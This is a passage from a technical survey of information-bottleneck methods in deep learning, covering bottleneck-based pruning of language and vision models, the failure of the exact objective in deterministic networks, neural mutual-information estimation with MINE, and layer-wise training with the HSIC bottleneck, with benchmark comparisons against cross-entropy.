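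A faster version of VTrans trains only the multipliers and a few other parameters. When it removed half of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the average score on six reasoning tasks fell from 70.5% to 52.4%. The main benefit in this test was speed, as VTrans took two hours, while LoRAPrune and Bonsai took more than 24 hours and 40 hours to reach similar averages of 52.2% and 52.3%. LLM-Pruner took one hour. The table lists its average as 45.95%, but its six scores average 50.9%, so VTrans leads it by about 1.6 points.

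Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal extended the approach to more LLaMA models and to Mistral in *Efficient LLM Pruning with Global Token-Dependency Awareness and Hardware-Adapted Inference*. They report up to 90% less pruning time with competitive performance. The pruned models run up to 60% faster once a final step adjusts their dimensions to suit the graphics processor.

### Pruning the input to a layer

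Other researchers use the bottleneck to remove tokens, the pieces of an image or text that a transformer processes, and leave the network intact. Rao and colleagues add noise to the tokens of an image during training. The total noise is fixed, so the network has to learn which tokens should get less of it, and at test time it drops the noisiest tokens. On ImageNet, keeping half the tokens from an early layer onwards reduced the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 80.5% to 78.7%. Dropping tokens at random reduced it to 76.6%.

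*IF-Prune* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on a VIB loss, with one Gaussian code per image token and a learned marginal. A small model takes the image and the user's question as input, and each token's importance score is the divergence of its code from the marginal. A larger model then receives only the highest-scoring tokens. With 5% of the image tokens, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 kept 95.4% of its original performance over eight benchmarks. SGP, which ranks tokens by a small model's attention, kept 88.9%.

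The advantage disappears with milder pruning. With 20% of the tokens, IF-Prune kept 99.4% and SGP kept 98.8%, while on a smaller InternVL2 model SGP was slightly ahead, at 98.3% to 97.6%. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned their small model for the task, whereas SGP uses a pretrained one without fine-tuning, so some of the gain with 5% of the tokens may come from the extra training.

### Information criteria without a bottleneck loss

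Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient VLMs*, prune attention heads in the vision part of Qwen2-VL-7B using an objective adapted from the information bottleneck. They replace the compression term with effective rank, a measure of how many directions a layer's outputs occupy, and the relevance term with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the layer's singular values before and after pruning. They state that optimising these quantities is equivalent to optimising the mutual information. That cannot hold in general, because stretching a layer's outputs along one direction changes the effective rank but not the mutual information, and the distance does not involve the label.

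The full loss also includes the ordinary task loss and an $\ell_1$ penalty on the heads. With 69% of the heads removed, accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.6% on questions about text in images, but from 81.8% to 62.6% on general questions about images. The abstract's claim of negligible degradation fits only the text questions. YOPO, a pruning method without this theory, scored 73.7% and 63.6% respectively. The effective-rank term did help, since without it accuracy on the text questions was 58.9% at nearly the same pruning rate.

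*MI-PRUN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deletes whole transformer blocks whose output has high mutual information with their input, on the grounds that such blocks change little. This rule is compatible with VIBNet's, although it appears to reverse it. A transformer carries each block's input forward along a separate connection, so deleting a block that only copies its input loses nothing, whereas deleting a neuron loses whatever it carried. But high mutual information does not prove that a block is a copy, because an invertible transformation also preserves the information in its input and may be useful to the next block.

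MI-PRUN averaged 63.2% over ten benchmarks after removing about 15% of Llama2-7B. The full model scored 65.9%, and ShortGPT, which picks blocks by how similar their input and output are, scored 51.7%. The WSC benchmark accounts for 2.7 points of MI-PRUN's lead over ShortGPT, with scores of 63.46% and 36.54%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if each pruned model gave the same answer to every question and the two models chose opposite answers. On Qwen-7B, MI-PRUN scored 65.4% and ShortGPT 65.1%, both well below the full model's 74.5%.

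## Deterministic networks: when the objective breaks down and how added noise repairs it

VIBNet trains with noise but runs without it, because most networks in use are deterministic. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, showed that training a deterministic network without noise, directly on the exact objective $-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)$, fails even when the joint distribution of inputs and labels is known. The objective is infinite or flat for almost all weights, and a layer that minimises it can still be hard to classify from.

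### An objective that is infinite or flat

Take a single sigmoid neuron with weight 1, and let its input $X$ be uniform between 0 and 1. Its output $Z$ then lies between 0.50 and 0.73. The entropy of the output is 7.8 bits if we round it to three decimal places, 11.2 bits with four places, and 17.8 bits with six. Because the input determines the output, all of this entropy is information about the input. It grows without limit as the rounding gets finer, so the exact $I(Z;X)$ is infinite.

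The same holds for every weight except zero, where the output is constant. For any positive $\beta$, the objective is zero when the weight is zero and infinite otherwise, so minimising it would set the weight to zero.

Amjad and Geiger's theorem extends this to whole networks. It assumes at least part of the input distribution has a continuous density. The activation function must either be smooth and strictly increasing, like the sigmoid, or change distances only by bounded factors, like the leaky ReLU. Then $I(Z_l;X)$ is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. The proof uses information dimension, which is roughly the number of bits that each further binary digit of precision adds to a variable's entropy. If the whole input has a continuous density on a bounded region, a layer's dimension is at least the width of the narrowest layer up to that point. If only part of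 the input distribution has one, the layer's dimension can be lower but is still above 0. Given the input, the layer has a single value, so its dimension is 0. The mutual information could be finite only if the layer's dimension were the same whether or not the input is given.

They stress that the correct value of the compression term is infinite, not merely hard to compute. An estimate from data therefore reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether ordinary training compresses.

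Digital images and finite training sets avoid the infinity but create a different problem. With finitely many inputs, $I(Z;X) = H(Z)$, which changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing a code. Amjad and Geiger illustrate this problem with a small ReLU network that computes a ramp. The output is 0 up to some point $a$, rises to 0.25 at $a + 0.25$, and stays there.

Suppose the inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with equal probability. For $a$ from 0.20 to 0.35, the inputs 0.6 and 0.8 produce the same output and the other two each produce a different one, so the layer holds 1.5 bits. For $a$ between 0.35 and 0.40, all four outputs differ and the layer holds 2 bits. The compression term jumps at 0.35 and has zero slope on either side, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust $a$.

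Relevance is also flat. If each training image has its own code, that code determines the image's label, so a network with random weights can already have the maximum relevance on its training data.

### Equal scores for unequal layers

The objective also gives the same value to a layer and to every invertible recoding of it. In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples, the inputs form four separate groups with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. Suppose the groups are equally likely, and one network maps them to 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 1, while another maps them to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Both outputs contain 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. But a threshold at 1/2 classifies every input correctly from the first output and only half of them from the second, which is no better than guessing.

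The paper's second example concerns noise. Class 0 occupies a thin strip along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1/2, and class 1 a thin strip along the vertical axis, from 1/2 to 1. One neuron adds the two coordinates and another reads only the vertical one. The objective has the same value for both neurons, but the best threshold is 0.5 for the sum and 0.25 for the vertical coordinate. If noise moves a class 1 input from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.4), only the neuron that adds the coordinates misclassifies it.

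Unlike the exact compression term, VIB's bound on it can change under an invertible transformation of the code. A Gaussian code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats. Doubling both numbers for every input is invertible, so the mutual information stays the same, but the penalty for this code rises to 2 nats. Minimizing the bound therefore favours compact codes near the origin.

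### Four possible repairs

Amjad and Geiger propose four changes:

| Change | Benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Measure information after a fixed rule has turned the output into a class | Finite, and favours outputs that the rule can read | Still piecewise constant, and no more robust |
| Treat the outputs as class probabilities and draw the class at random | Finite, with useful gradients | The compression term has little left to do |
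| Add noise inside the network | Finite, and can favour robust, well-separated classes | The network is no longer deterministic |
| Add noise or rounding only when measuring information | Finite, and the network stays deterministic | The noise has to suit the layer's scale, and rounding leaves the objective flat on finite data |

Suppose a layer encodes two equally likely inputs. If the layer is deterministic, the codes carry 1 bit of information about the input if they differ at all and 0 bits if they coincide. With Gaussian noise, they carry 0.16 bits when they are one standard deviation apart, 0.49 at two, and 0.91 at four. The information now changes smoothly with distance, so it has a gradient, and codes that lie close together count as compressed.

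Amjad and Geiger recommend adapting the noise to the statistics of the layer. They warn that if the noise has a fixed size, the network can lower the compression term by scaling down all its outputs, without changing the layer's structure.

They attribute the reported successes of bottleneck training, including VIB's, to such changes and not to the bottleneck principle. The argument is theoretical and includes no new experiments, but existing experiments do not contradict it. VIB's KL term raised accuracy on ImageNet features by more than a percentage point, but that term penalises a code's position as well as its information. They suggest that penalties designed directly for a useful geometry, such as tight and well-separated classes, may work better than repairs to the information terms.

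### When the input fixes the label

The labels cause a further difficulty that noise does not remove. In most image datasets each image has one correct label, so the input determines the label and $I(X;Y) = H(Y)$. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that, in this case, varying $\beta$ cannot trace the trade-off between relevance and compression.

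A layer's relevance can exceed neither $I(Z;X)$ nor $H(Y)$. A simple random code reaches this limit: with probability $p$ it reveals the label, and otherwise it sends a blank. Both its relevance and its information about the input are $p\,H(Y)$. The information curve is therefore a straight line of slope 1 up to $H(Y)$, and flat from there on. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X) \;\ge\; -(1-\beta)\, I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; -(1-\beta)\, H(Y)$$

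and both are equalities only at the corner of the curve, where the layer holds the label and nothing else. Every $\beta$ in this range has the same optimum. At $\beta = 1$ the whole sloping line is optimal, and above 1 only a layer that holds no information is.

Their remedy is to square the compression term:

$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)^2$$

On the sloping line both information terms equal some value $r$, so the objective is $-r + \beta r^2$. Its minimum is at $r = 1/(2\beta)$, or at the corner if that exceeds $H(Y)$. Suppose that in the toy problem the bit $A$ always equals the label, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit:

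| $\beta$ | Optimal relevance, ordinary penalty (bits) | Optimal relevance, squared penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

In a test on MNIST, a network trained with the ordinary penalty switched between keeping the label information and discarding it at a $\beta$ of about 0.45. In theory the switch happens at 1, but an upper bound that overstates the compression term would make it happen at a smaller $\beta$.

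The squared penalty makes every compromise between compression and prediction reachable, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting codes are useful. For example, a code that discards the label at random half the time and reveals it otherwise is optimal at 0.5 bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that trivial solutions of this kind exist all along the curve. Approximate versions of these problems arise when the input almost determines the label. In *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, Kolchinsky and co-authors call the failure of $\beta$ a serious issue for supervised learning.

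It also changes the meaning of $\beta$ in the earlier experiments. The best VIB networks on MNIST used $\beta = 10^{-3}$ and had codes of roughly 10 to 100 bits, as measured by the upper bound. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, including this one, the exact optimum is a 3.3-bit code that identifies the digit. The choice of $\beta$ therefore affected the results mainly through the approximations: Gaussian noise, a fixed marginal and networks of limited size.

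For a chain of layers, the exact optimum is the same at every layer for any weights $\beta_l$ between 0 and 1. At this optimum, even the first hidden layer holds only the label, so it would have to solve the whole classification problem. If the output predicts perfectly, the data-processing inequality guarantees that every layer has the full relevance $H(Y)$. The layers can then differ in how much they compress, but not in relevance.

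### Separate weights for the class and the rest

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, address a related weakness of a single $\beta$. They sort the labels into groups $C$, which can be the classes themselves, and split the compression term into information about the group and residual information:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X \mid C)$$

With $C = Y$, this is the split used in the conditional entropy bottleneck. They keep both the usual penalty, with weight $\beta_s$, and a penalty on the residual part, with weight $\beta_c$, and argue that using two weights gives more control than using one.

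For the exact information terms with $C = Y$, the second weight adds nothing. Substituting the split gives

$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta_s I(Z;X) + \beta_c I(Z;X \mid Y) = (1+\beta_c)\Big[-I(Z;Y) + \tfrac{\beta_s+\beta_c}{1+\beta_c}\, I(Z;X)\Big]$$

which is the ordinary objective multiplied by a constant. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are equivalent to a single $\beta$ of 0.25. If the input fixes the label, the optimum is still at the corner. The two penalties do differ if $C$ merges several classes, because the objective then has an extra reward for information about the group.

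They also differ once variational bounds replace the exact terms. The residual bound uses a separate distribution for each class, as in the conditional entropy bottleneck, and Zhang and colleagues place the centres of these distributions equally far apart. This imposes the kind of geometry that Amjad and Geiger recommend. However, the method requires a stochastic encoder, and the theory excludes the deterministic limit, so it does not repair the infinite compression term.

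The largest gains came with little data. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, the two penalties raised accuracy averaged over classes from 92.90% to 94.52% with the full training set, and from 63.49% to 72.22% with 1% of it. Center Loss, a purely geometric penalty that pulls codes towards the centre of their class without using mutual information, reached 69.78% in the 1% test, about 70% of the same improvement.

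### Estimating information with a second network

To train a deterministic network on an information objective, one needs an estimate of mutual information that has a gradient. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, obtain one by training a second network. Their estimator, MINE, uses the fact that $I(X;Z)$ is the divergence between two distributions of pairs: real pairs $(x,z)$, and pairs in which $x$ and $z$ come from different examples. The second network, called the statistics network, gives each pair a score $T(x,z)$. For any scoring function, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a lower bound:

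$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

To see why, we can use the scores $T(x,z)$ to reweight the mismatched pairs, which gives the distribution $q(x,z) = p(x)p(z)\,e^{T(x,z)}/\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}[e^T]$. The difference between the two sides is $D_{KL}(p(x,z)\,\|\,q(x,z))$, which is never negative. It is zero when the score is $\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)p(z)}$, up to a constant.

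For two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, the best scores are $\ln 1.8$ for a pair that agrees and $\ln 0.2$ for a pair that does not, which make the bound equal to the true mutual information of 0.531 bits. With cruder scores of +0.5 and −0.5, the bound is only 0.404 bits.

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real pairs.
2. Shuffle the $z$ values within the batch to make mismatched pairs.
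3. Compute the bound from the scores of both sets.
4. Change the weights of the statistics network to raise it.

The gradient is biased because it involves the logarithm of an average over a small batch. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the batch average in the gradient's denominator with a moving average over earlier batches.

The estimate provably converges to the true information with enough data and a suitable network, but the guarantee for a finite sample requires a very large amount of data. For a statistics network with 10,000 weights and scores between −5 and 5, it takes more than 500 million examples to guarantee an accuracy of 0.1 nats. The estimator can work with far fewer. On pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, it was clearly more accurate than a standard nearest-neighbour method. However, *CCMI* (2019) reports that such estimators are very sensitive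 to network size and training settings, and hard to tune even in toy problems.

MINE also includes the cross-entropy loss as a special case. Let $q(y \mid z)$ be any classifier that reads the layer, and let the score be $T(y,z) = \log\frac{q(y \mid z)}{p(y)}$. The average of $e^T$ over mismatched pairs is then exactly 1, because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, and the bound becomes VIB's relevance bound. Maximising a layer's relevance with MINE is therefore close to attaching a small classifier to the layer and training both by maximum likelihood. But MINE's scores need not form a probability distribution, which can make the bound tighter.

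### One layer at a time, with noise only in the measurement

Elad, Haviv and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*, used this estimator to train deterministic networks. Their aim was to test Tishby and Zaslavsky's claim that a network performs best when every layer reaches the best value of its own bottleneck objective. For layer $l$, with output $L_l$, they maximise

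$$I(Y;L_l) - \beta\, I(X;L_l+\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. This is the last of Amjad and Geiger's repairs. The noise enters only the compression term, and the next layer receives the clean output $L_l$.

Elad and colleagues train the first hidden layer together with two statistics networks, one for each information term, alternating updates between the layer and the statistics networks. Once the layer has converged, they fix its weights and train the next one. After the last layer, they freeze the whole network and fit one more linear layer by cross-entropy to turn the final output into a class prediction.

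Ordinary MINE estimated the compression term poorly. As the noise shrinks to zero, the true value goes to infinity, but the estimate did not. Elad and colleagues therefore built an architecture-aware version, AA-MINE, whose statistics network contains a copy of the layers up to $l$. The form of the best score shows why this helps. Let $F(x)$ be the function those layers compute and $u = F(x) + \varepsilon$ the noisy output. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the best score is, up to a constant,

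$$T(x,u) = -\frac{\|u - F(x)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log p(u)$$

It depends on the input only through $F(x)$. An ordinary statistics network would have to learn $F$ from data, while AA-MINE already includes it and has to learn only the distribution of the noisy outputs. In a test on a three-layer network with random weights, the AA-MINE estimate grew without limit as the noise vanished and fell steadily as the noise increased. This trend is correct, but the test does not establish how accurate the intermediate values are.

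Both versions are lower bounds, which suits the relevance term but not the compression term. The layer and the relevance estimator both raise the relevance bound, and the true relevance is at least as high as that bound. For compression, the estimator raises its bound while the layer lowers it. The layer can lower it by removing information about the input or by storing that information in a form the statistics network fails to detect. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) notes that MINE's lower bound is valuable for estimating channel capacity, where the estimate is a safe minimum. A compression penalty needs an upper bound, such as the one VIB provides.

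### The link to weight decay

The compression term is the entropy of the noisy output minus its entropy given the input:

$$I(X;L+\varepsilon) = h(L+\varepsilon) - h(L+\varepsilon \mid X)$$

Here $h$ is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. Given the input, only the noise is uncertain, so the second part is $\tfrac12\log|2\pi e\,\Sigma_\varepsilon|$, where $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ is the covariance of the noise. This part does not depend on the weights, so the penalty acts only on how spread out the noisy outputs are.

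Now let the layer be linear, $L = WX + b$, and the input Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_X$. The noisy output is then Gaussian with covariance $W\Sigma_XW^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon$, and

$$I(X;L+\varepsilon) = \tfrac12 \log \frac{|W\Sigma_XW^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon|}{|\Sigma_\varepsilon|}$$

For one weight $w$, with input and noise of variance 1, this is $\tfrac12\ln(1+w^2)$ in nats. When $w$ is small it is nearly $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is weight decay. The two differ for larger weights, as their slopes show:

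| Weight $w$ | Slope of weight decay, $w$ | Slope of the information penalty, $w/(1+w^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |

The information penalty pulls no harder on a weight of 10 than on one of 0.1. Like VIBNet's penalty, it spares strong signals. The information penalty also depends on the data, because a weight contributes more to the spread of the output when its input varies more.

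However, VIBNet's noise grows with the neuron's output, while the noise here has a fixed size. That leaves the loophole that Amjad and Geiger warned about. Reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the compression term from 0.5 bits to 0.007. The relevance term contains no noise, so the exact relevance does not change. A layer could therefore keep all its information about the label while shrinking its outputs towards zero, which would remove almost all of the penalty. The next layer could then scale the outputs up again.

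In practice, the relevance estimator works poorly on very small outputs, so shrinking them lowers the estimated relevance. The balance between compression and relevance then depends on the size and training of the statistics networks as well as on $\beta$. If both terms used the same noise, the layer could not reduce the compression term by shrinking its outputs without also losing relevant information.

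In plots of the first layer at $\beta = 100$, Elad and colleagues found that the layer's outputs gathered into distinct clusters, which they describe as a form of compression. These plots fit the reading above, because if both terms contained the same noise, a constant layer would be optimal for any $\beta$ above 1.

### Results against cross-entropy

Elad and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, with all the training data and with 1% of it, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The baseline is ordinary end-to-end training with cross-entropy. They also ran the layer-by-layer method with the relevance term alone:

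| Data | Cross-entropy | Relevance only | Relevance and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 85.78% | 85.12% | 86.57% |
| MNIST, 100% | 97.73% | 97.77% | 98.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.23% | 60.59% | 61.75% |

Adding compression to the relevance-only objective raised accuracy in all three tests, by 1.45, 0.32 and 1.16 points. The largest gain came with the least data, as one would expect from Tishby and Zaslavsky's argument about generalisation. With 1% of MNIST, the method beat cross-entropy only when the compression term was included. On CIFAR-10, it kept about two thirds of its 3.52-point lead without compression.

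The MNIST differences are small. The lead on the full dataset is 36 images out of 10,000, and the table gives no spread between runs. With 1% of the data, the result may also depend on which 600 or so images the network was trained on.

The compression term acts like weight decay, but the table does not include the natural comparison, cross-entropy with well-tuned weight decay. Without it, it is unclear whether limiting information about the input matters or whether any reasonable limit on the weights would have helped as much.

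### How direct the validation is

The baselines were weak, so matching them does not show that the method would match a good network. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, convolutional networks trained by cross-entropy score above 90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.23% here. Even the fully connected deterministic network in Nguyen and Choi's preprint reached 53.91%. On MNIST, the bottleneck method's error of 1.91% is higher than the 1.38% that Alemi and colleagues got from maximum likelihood alone.

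Lyu and colleagues got contrary results on CIFAR-10, where layer-by-layer training with local classifiers and no compression did worse than end-to-end training for all three networks. Elad and colleagues' relevance-only run used nearly the same procedure, given the relation between MINE and cross-entropy, yet it beat end-to-end training by 2.36 points. The most likely explanation is that Elad and colleagues' end-to-end network had room for improvement.

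Elad and colleagues describe their layers as trained without any classification loss. This is formally correct, but the relevance estimator does much the same job as a classifier. The estimator may also explain why the final linear layer works. Exact mutual information stays the same when a representation is scrambled invertibly, so maximising it gives no reason to expect classes that a linear layer can separate. But a statistics network of limited size can extract class information more easily from some arrangements than others, and training the layer with that network favours those arrangements.

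They defend the final linear layer by arguing that an invertible linear map changes no information and, with no nonlinearity before it, adds no capacity. Both points hold if the map is invertible, but fitting by cross-entropy does not guarantee that it is. The fit also uses the labels to find the best linear readout of the output, so the reported accuracy is that of a network whose last step was trained by maximum likelihood. Fitting the same layer to a frozen network with random weights would show how much that step contributes.

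The experiment tested the hypothesis that performance is best when every layer's objective is at its optimum, but it does not establish that any layer reached that optimum. Each layer was trained after earlier layers had been frozen, using estimates, one of which had the wrong sign for a penalty. For images with a single correct label, the exact optimum without noise would be a first layer that contains only the label. Elad and colleagues did show that a deterministic network can learn useful layers from local, noisy estimates of information, and that training with the noisy penalty worked better than training on relevance alone in each of their three tests.

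The method is also laborious because every layer needs its own two statistics networks, and the one for compression contains a copy of all the layers below. Lyu and colleagues' entropy estimate needs no extra networks, and neither does the HSIC bottleneck, which uses a kernel measure of dependence.

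## A kernel measure in place of mutual information: the HSIC bottleneck and separately trained layers

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by comparing examples in pairs, without added noise. *The HSIC Bottleneck* (Ma, Lewis and Kleijn, 2020) used it for both terms of the bottleneck objective and trained every layer without backpropagation. The paper reported accuracy close to that of cross-entropy on small image datasets, but in later tests on a larger network the method was much less accurate than cross-entropy. One possible reason, suggested by research on other locally trained networks, is that an early layer that learns only from its own objective can discard information that later layers need.

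### Dependence from pairs of examples

A kernel scores how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z') = \exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. For labels, a simple kernel gives 1 to two examples of the same class and 0 to any other pair. For a batch of $m$ examples, let $K$ be the table of similarities between layer outputs and $L$ the table of similarities between labels. Then

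$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y) = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac1m \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts the row and column means from each table. The trace then adds up the products of matching entries, so HSIC is large when examples with similar codes also have similar labels.

A batch from the toy problem has four inputs, $(A,B) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)$, with labels determined by $A$. If the layer copies $A$ and the kernel has $\sigma = 1$, two examples with the same $A$ have similarity 1, and two with different $A$ have similarity 0.607. After centring, the entries of $K$ are $\pm 0.197$ and those of $L$ are $\pm 0.5$, with matching signs. The sixteen products of corresponding entries add up to 1.574, and dividing by $3^2$ gives an HSIC of 0.175. If the layer copies $B$ instead, half the signs disagree, so the sum is zero.

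Ma and colleagues use a normalised version, which Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues (2007), in *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, introduced. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centred tables and a small constant $\epsilon$, it is

$$\mathrm{nHSIC}(Z,Y) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\tilde K \tilde L\big), \qquad \tilde K = \bar K(\bar K + \epsilon m I)^{-1}$$

and likewise for $\tilde L$. The values for the toy batch, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, are:

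| Layer output | HSIC with label | nHSIC with label | nHSIC with input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.175 | 0.933 | 0.895 |
| $3A$ | 0.440 | 0.961 | 0.922 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.140 | 0.922 | 2.401 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0.895 |

### Which properties survive

Like mutual information, HSIC detects nonlinear dependence, and with a Gaussian kernel it is zero only when the variables are independent. It is also easier to estimate. Ma and colleagues note that the estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, whatever the dimension of the data. But HSIC's value depends on geometry through the kernel, and *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) points out that it has no interpretation in bits.

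The table shows that HSIC lacks two other properties of mutual information. It is not invariant under invertible maps, since multiplying the layer's output by 3 raises its HSIC with the label from 0.175 to 0.440. It also violates the data-processing inequality, since dropping $B$ from a layer that holds both bits raises the HSIC with the label from 0.140 to 0.175.

Normalisation restores both properties in the limit. The lecture slides *Kernel dependence 8* show that, with unlimited data and suitable kernels, nHSIC equals the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. This divergence does not change under invertible recoding and obeys the data-processing inequality. In the toy batch, the first three layers all reach an nHSIC of 1 with the label as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

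HSIC and nHSIC both stay finite in a deterministic network. HSIC is bounded because Gaussian similarities never exceed 1, and nHSIC cannot exceed $m-1$ on a batch of $m$ examples. But the chi-squared divergence, like mutual information, is infinite for a deterministic layer with continuous outputs. nHSIC stays finite because of the batch size and $\epsilon$, which blurs small differences between codes much as added noise does.

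The normalised relevance term also has an exact link to regression. For $c$ equally frequent classes,

$$\mathrm{nHSIC}(Z,Y) = \frac{1}{1+c\,\epsilon}\Big[\,c - 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{c-1}\min_f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m \big(u_{ki} - f(z_i)\big)^2 + \epsilon m\|f\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

where the vectors $u_k$ recode the labels as $c-1$ uncorrelated targets of unit length, and $\|f\|^2$ penalises complicated functions. Raising the kernel relevance therefore lowers the squared error of the best penalised regression from the layer to the label. Squared error is the maximum-likelihood loss for Gaussian noise of fixed variance, so each layer in effect gets a maximum-likelihood decoder that the formula solves exactly on every batch. The weakness is that the regression fits and scores the same few examples. With a narrow kernel and a tiny $\epsilon$, it can fit any labels as long as every example has its own code.

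### Training without gradients between layers

For each layer, Ma and colleagues minimise

$$-\mathrm{nHSIC}(Z_l,Y) + \beta\,\mathrm{nHSIC}(Z_l,X)$$

They weight relevance by 500, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.002$. With ten balanced classes, the relevance term can reach 9, while the compression term multiplied by $\beta$ is at most 0.51 on a batch of 256 examples, so relevance dominates. The kernel width is $\sigma = 5$, scaled by the square root of the layer's dimension.

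Training on one batch goes as follows:

1. Compute the first layer's output from the input.
2. Differentiate the first layer's objective with respect to its own weights only, and update them.
3. Pass the output to the second layer, which treats it as fixed data, and do the same there.
4. Continue to the last layer, then take the next batch.

Elad and colleagues finish training one layer before starting the next, whereas here every layer learns from every batch. Lyu and colleagues consider updating every layer on every batch more computationally complex and less memory-efficient than their own greedy training.

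The objective depends only on similarities between examples, so it does not determine which output unit stands for which class. With ten units in the last layer, Ma and colleagues often found that each digit activated mainly one unit, in an arbitrary order (in one network, zeros activated unit 7 and ones activated unit 6). They could classify by matching each class to its most active unit. This pattern did not appear from every random start, so their second method, like Elad and colleagues', freezes the network and trains a final layer on its output with cross-entropy.

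### Accuracy against backpropagation

With five residual blocks, the HSIC bottleneck did slightly better than backpropagation on all three datasets:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, cross-entropy | 98.4% | 87.6% | 56.5% |
| HSIC bottleneck with softmax readout | 98.8% | 88.3% | 59.4% |

These results are from early in training, and the HSIC network had five epochs of bottleneck training before the readout. Ma and colleagues did little tuning of either method, and 56.5% is very low for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

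They also trained fully connected networks without skip connections. The two methods performed similarly with five hidden layers, but with 50, backpropagation did poorly while the HSIC bottleneck still learned. They show this in learning curves and give no final figures. The result makes sense because a gradient can vanish or explode as it passes through 50 layers, whereas a local gradient passes through only one. The result does not show that the extra layers were useful. Skip connections solve the same problem for backpropagation. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer residual network.

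The method performed much worse than cross-entropy on a stronger network. In *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 59.18% accuracy with the layer-by-layer HSIC bottleneck, against 95.32% with cross-entropy. They suggest that in a deep network, layers trained on local objectives do not pass enough of what they learn to the next layer.

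Pogodin and Latham (2020), in *Kernelized information bottleneck leads to biologically plausible 3-factor Hebbian learning*, also found that the original objective performed much worse than their own version. They object to the compression term because it compares inputs with a kernel on raw pixels. If pixel distances were a good guide to which images belong together, there would be little need to train a network. They replace the term with one that uses only the layer's own similarities. At the weight they use, their objective is, up to a constant, the average squared difference between the layer's centred similarities and the labels'. It trains each layer to place examples of the same class together and no longer measures information about the input.

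This worked better, but needed further changes to approach backpropagation's accuracy. In a fully connected network, the Gaussian kernel alone reached 94.6% on MNIST and 41.4% on CIFAR-10, while backpropagation reached 98.6% and 60.0%. Comparing groups of neurons instead of single ones, and rescaling each group's activity, raised the kernel results to 98.1% and 46.4%. In a convolutional network with the same changes, trained by plain gradient descent, the kernel method scored 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and backpropagation 91.0%. Doubling the number of channels nearly closed the gap, with the kernel method at 90.4% and backpropagation at 90.9%. With batch normalisation and a better optimiser, the gap widened again, with the kernel method at 91.0% and backpropagation at 94.3%.

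### The same terms added to cross-entropy

Wang, Jian and colleagues kept backpropagation and added the kernel terms for every layer to the cross-entropy loss. Their ablation separates the effects of relevance and compression:

| Loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.23% | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| With relevance terms | 99.33% | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| With relevance and compression terms | 98.90% | 95.35% | 34.85% |
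| With compression terms only | 11.38% | 10.03% | 10.10% |

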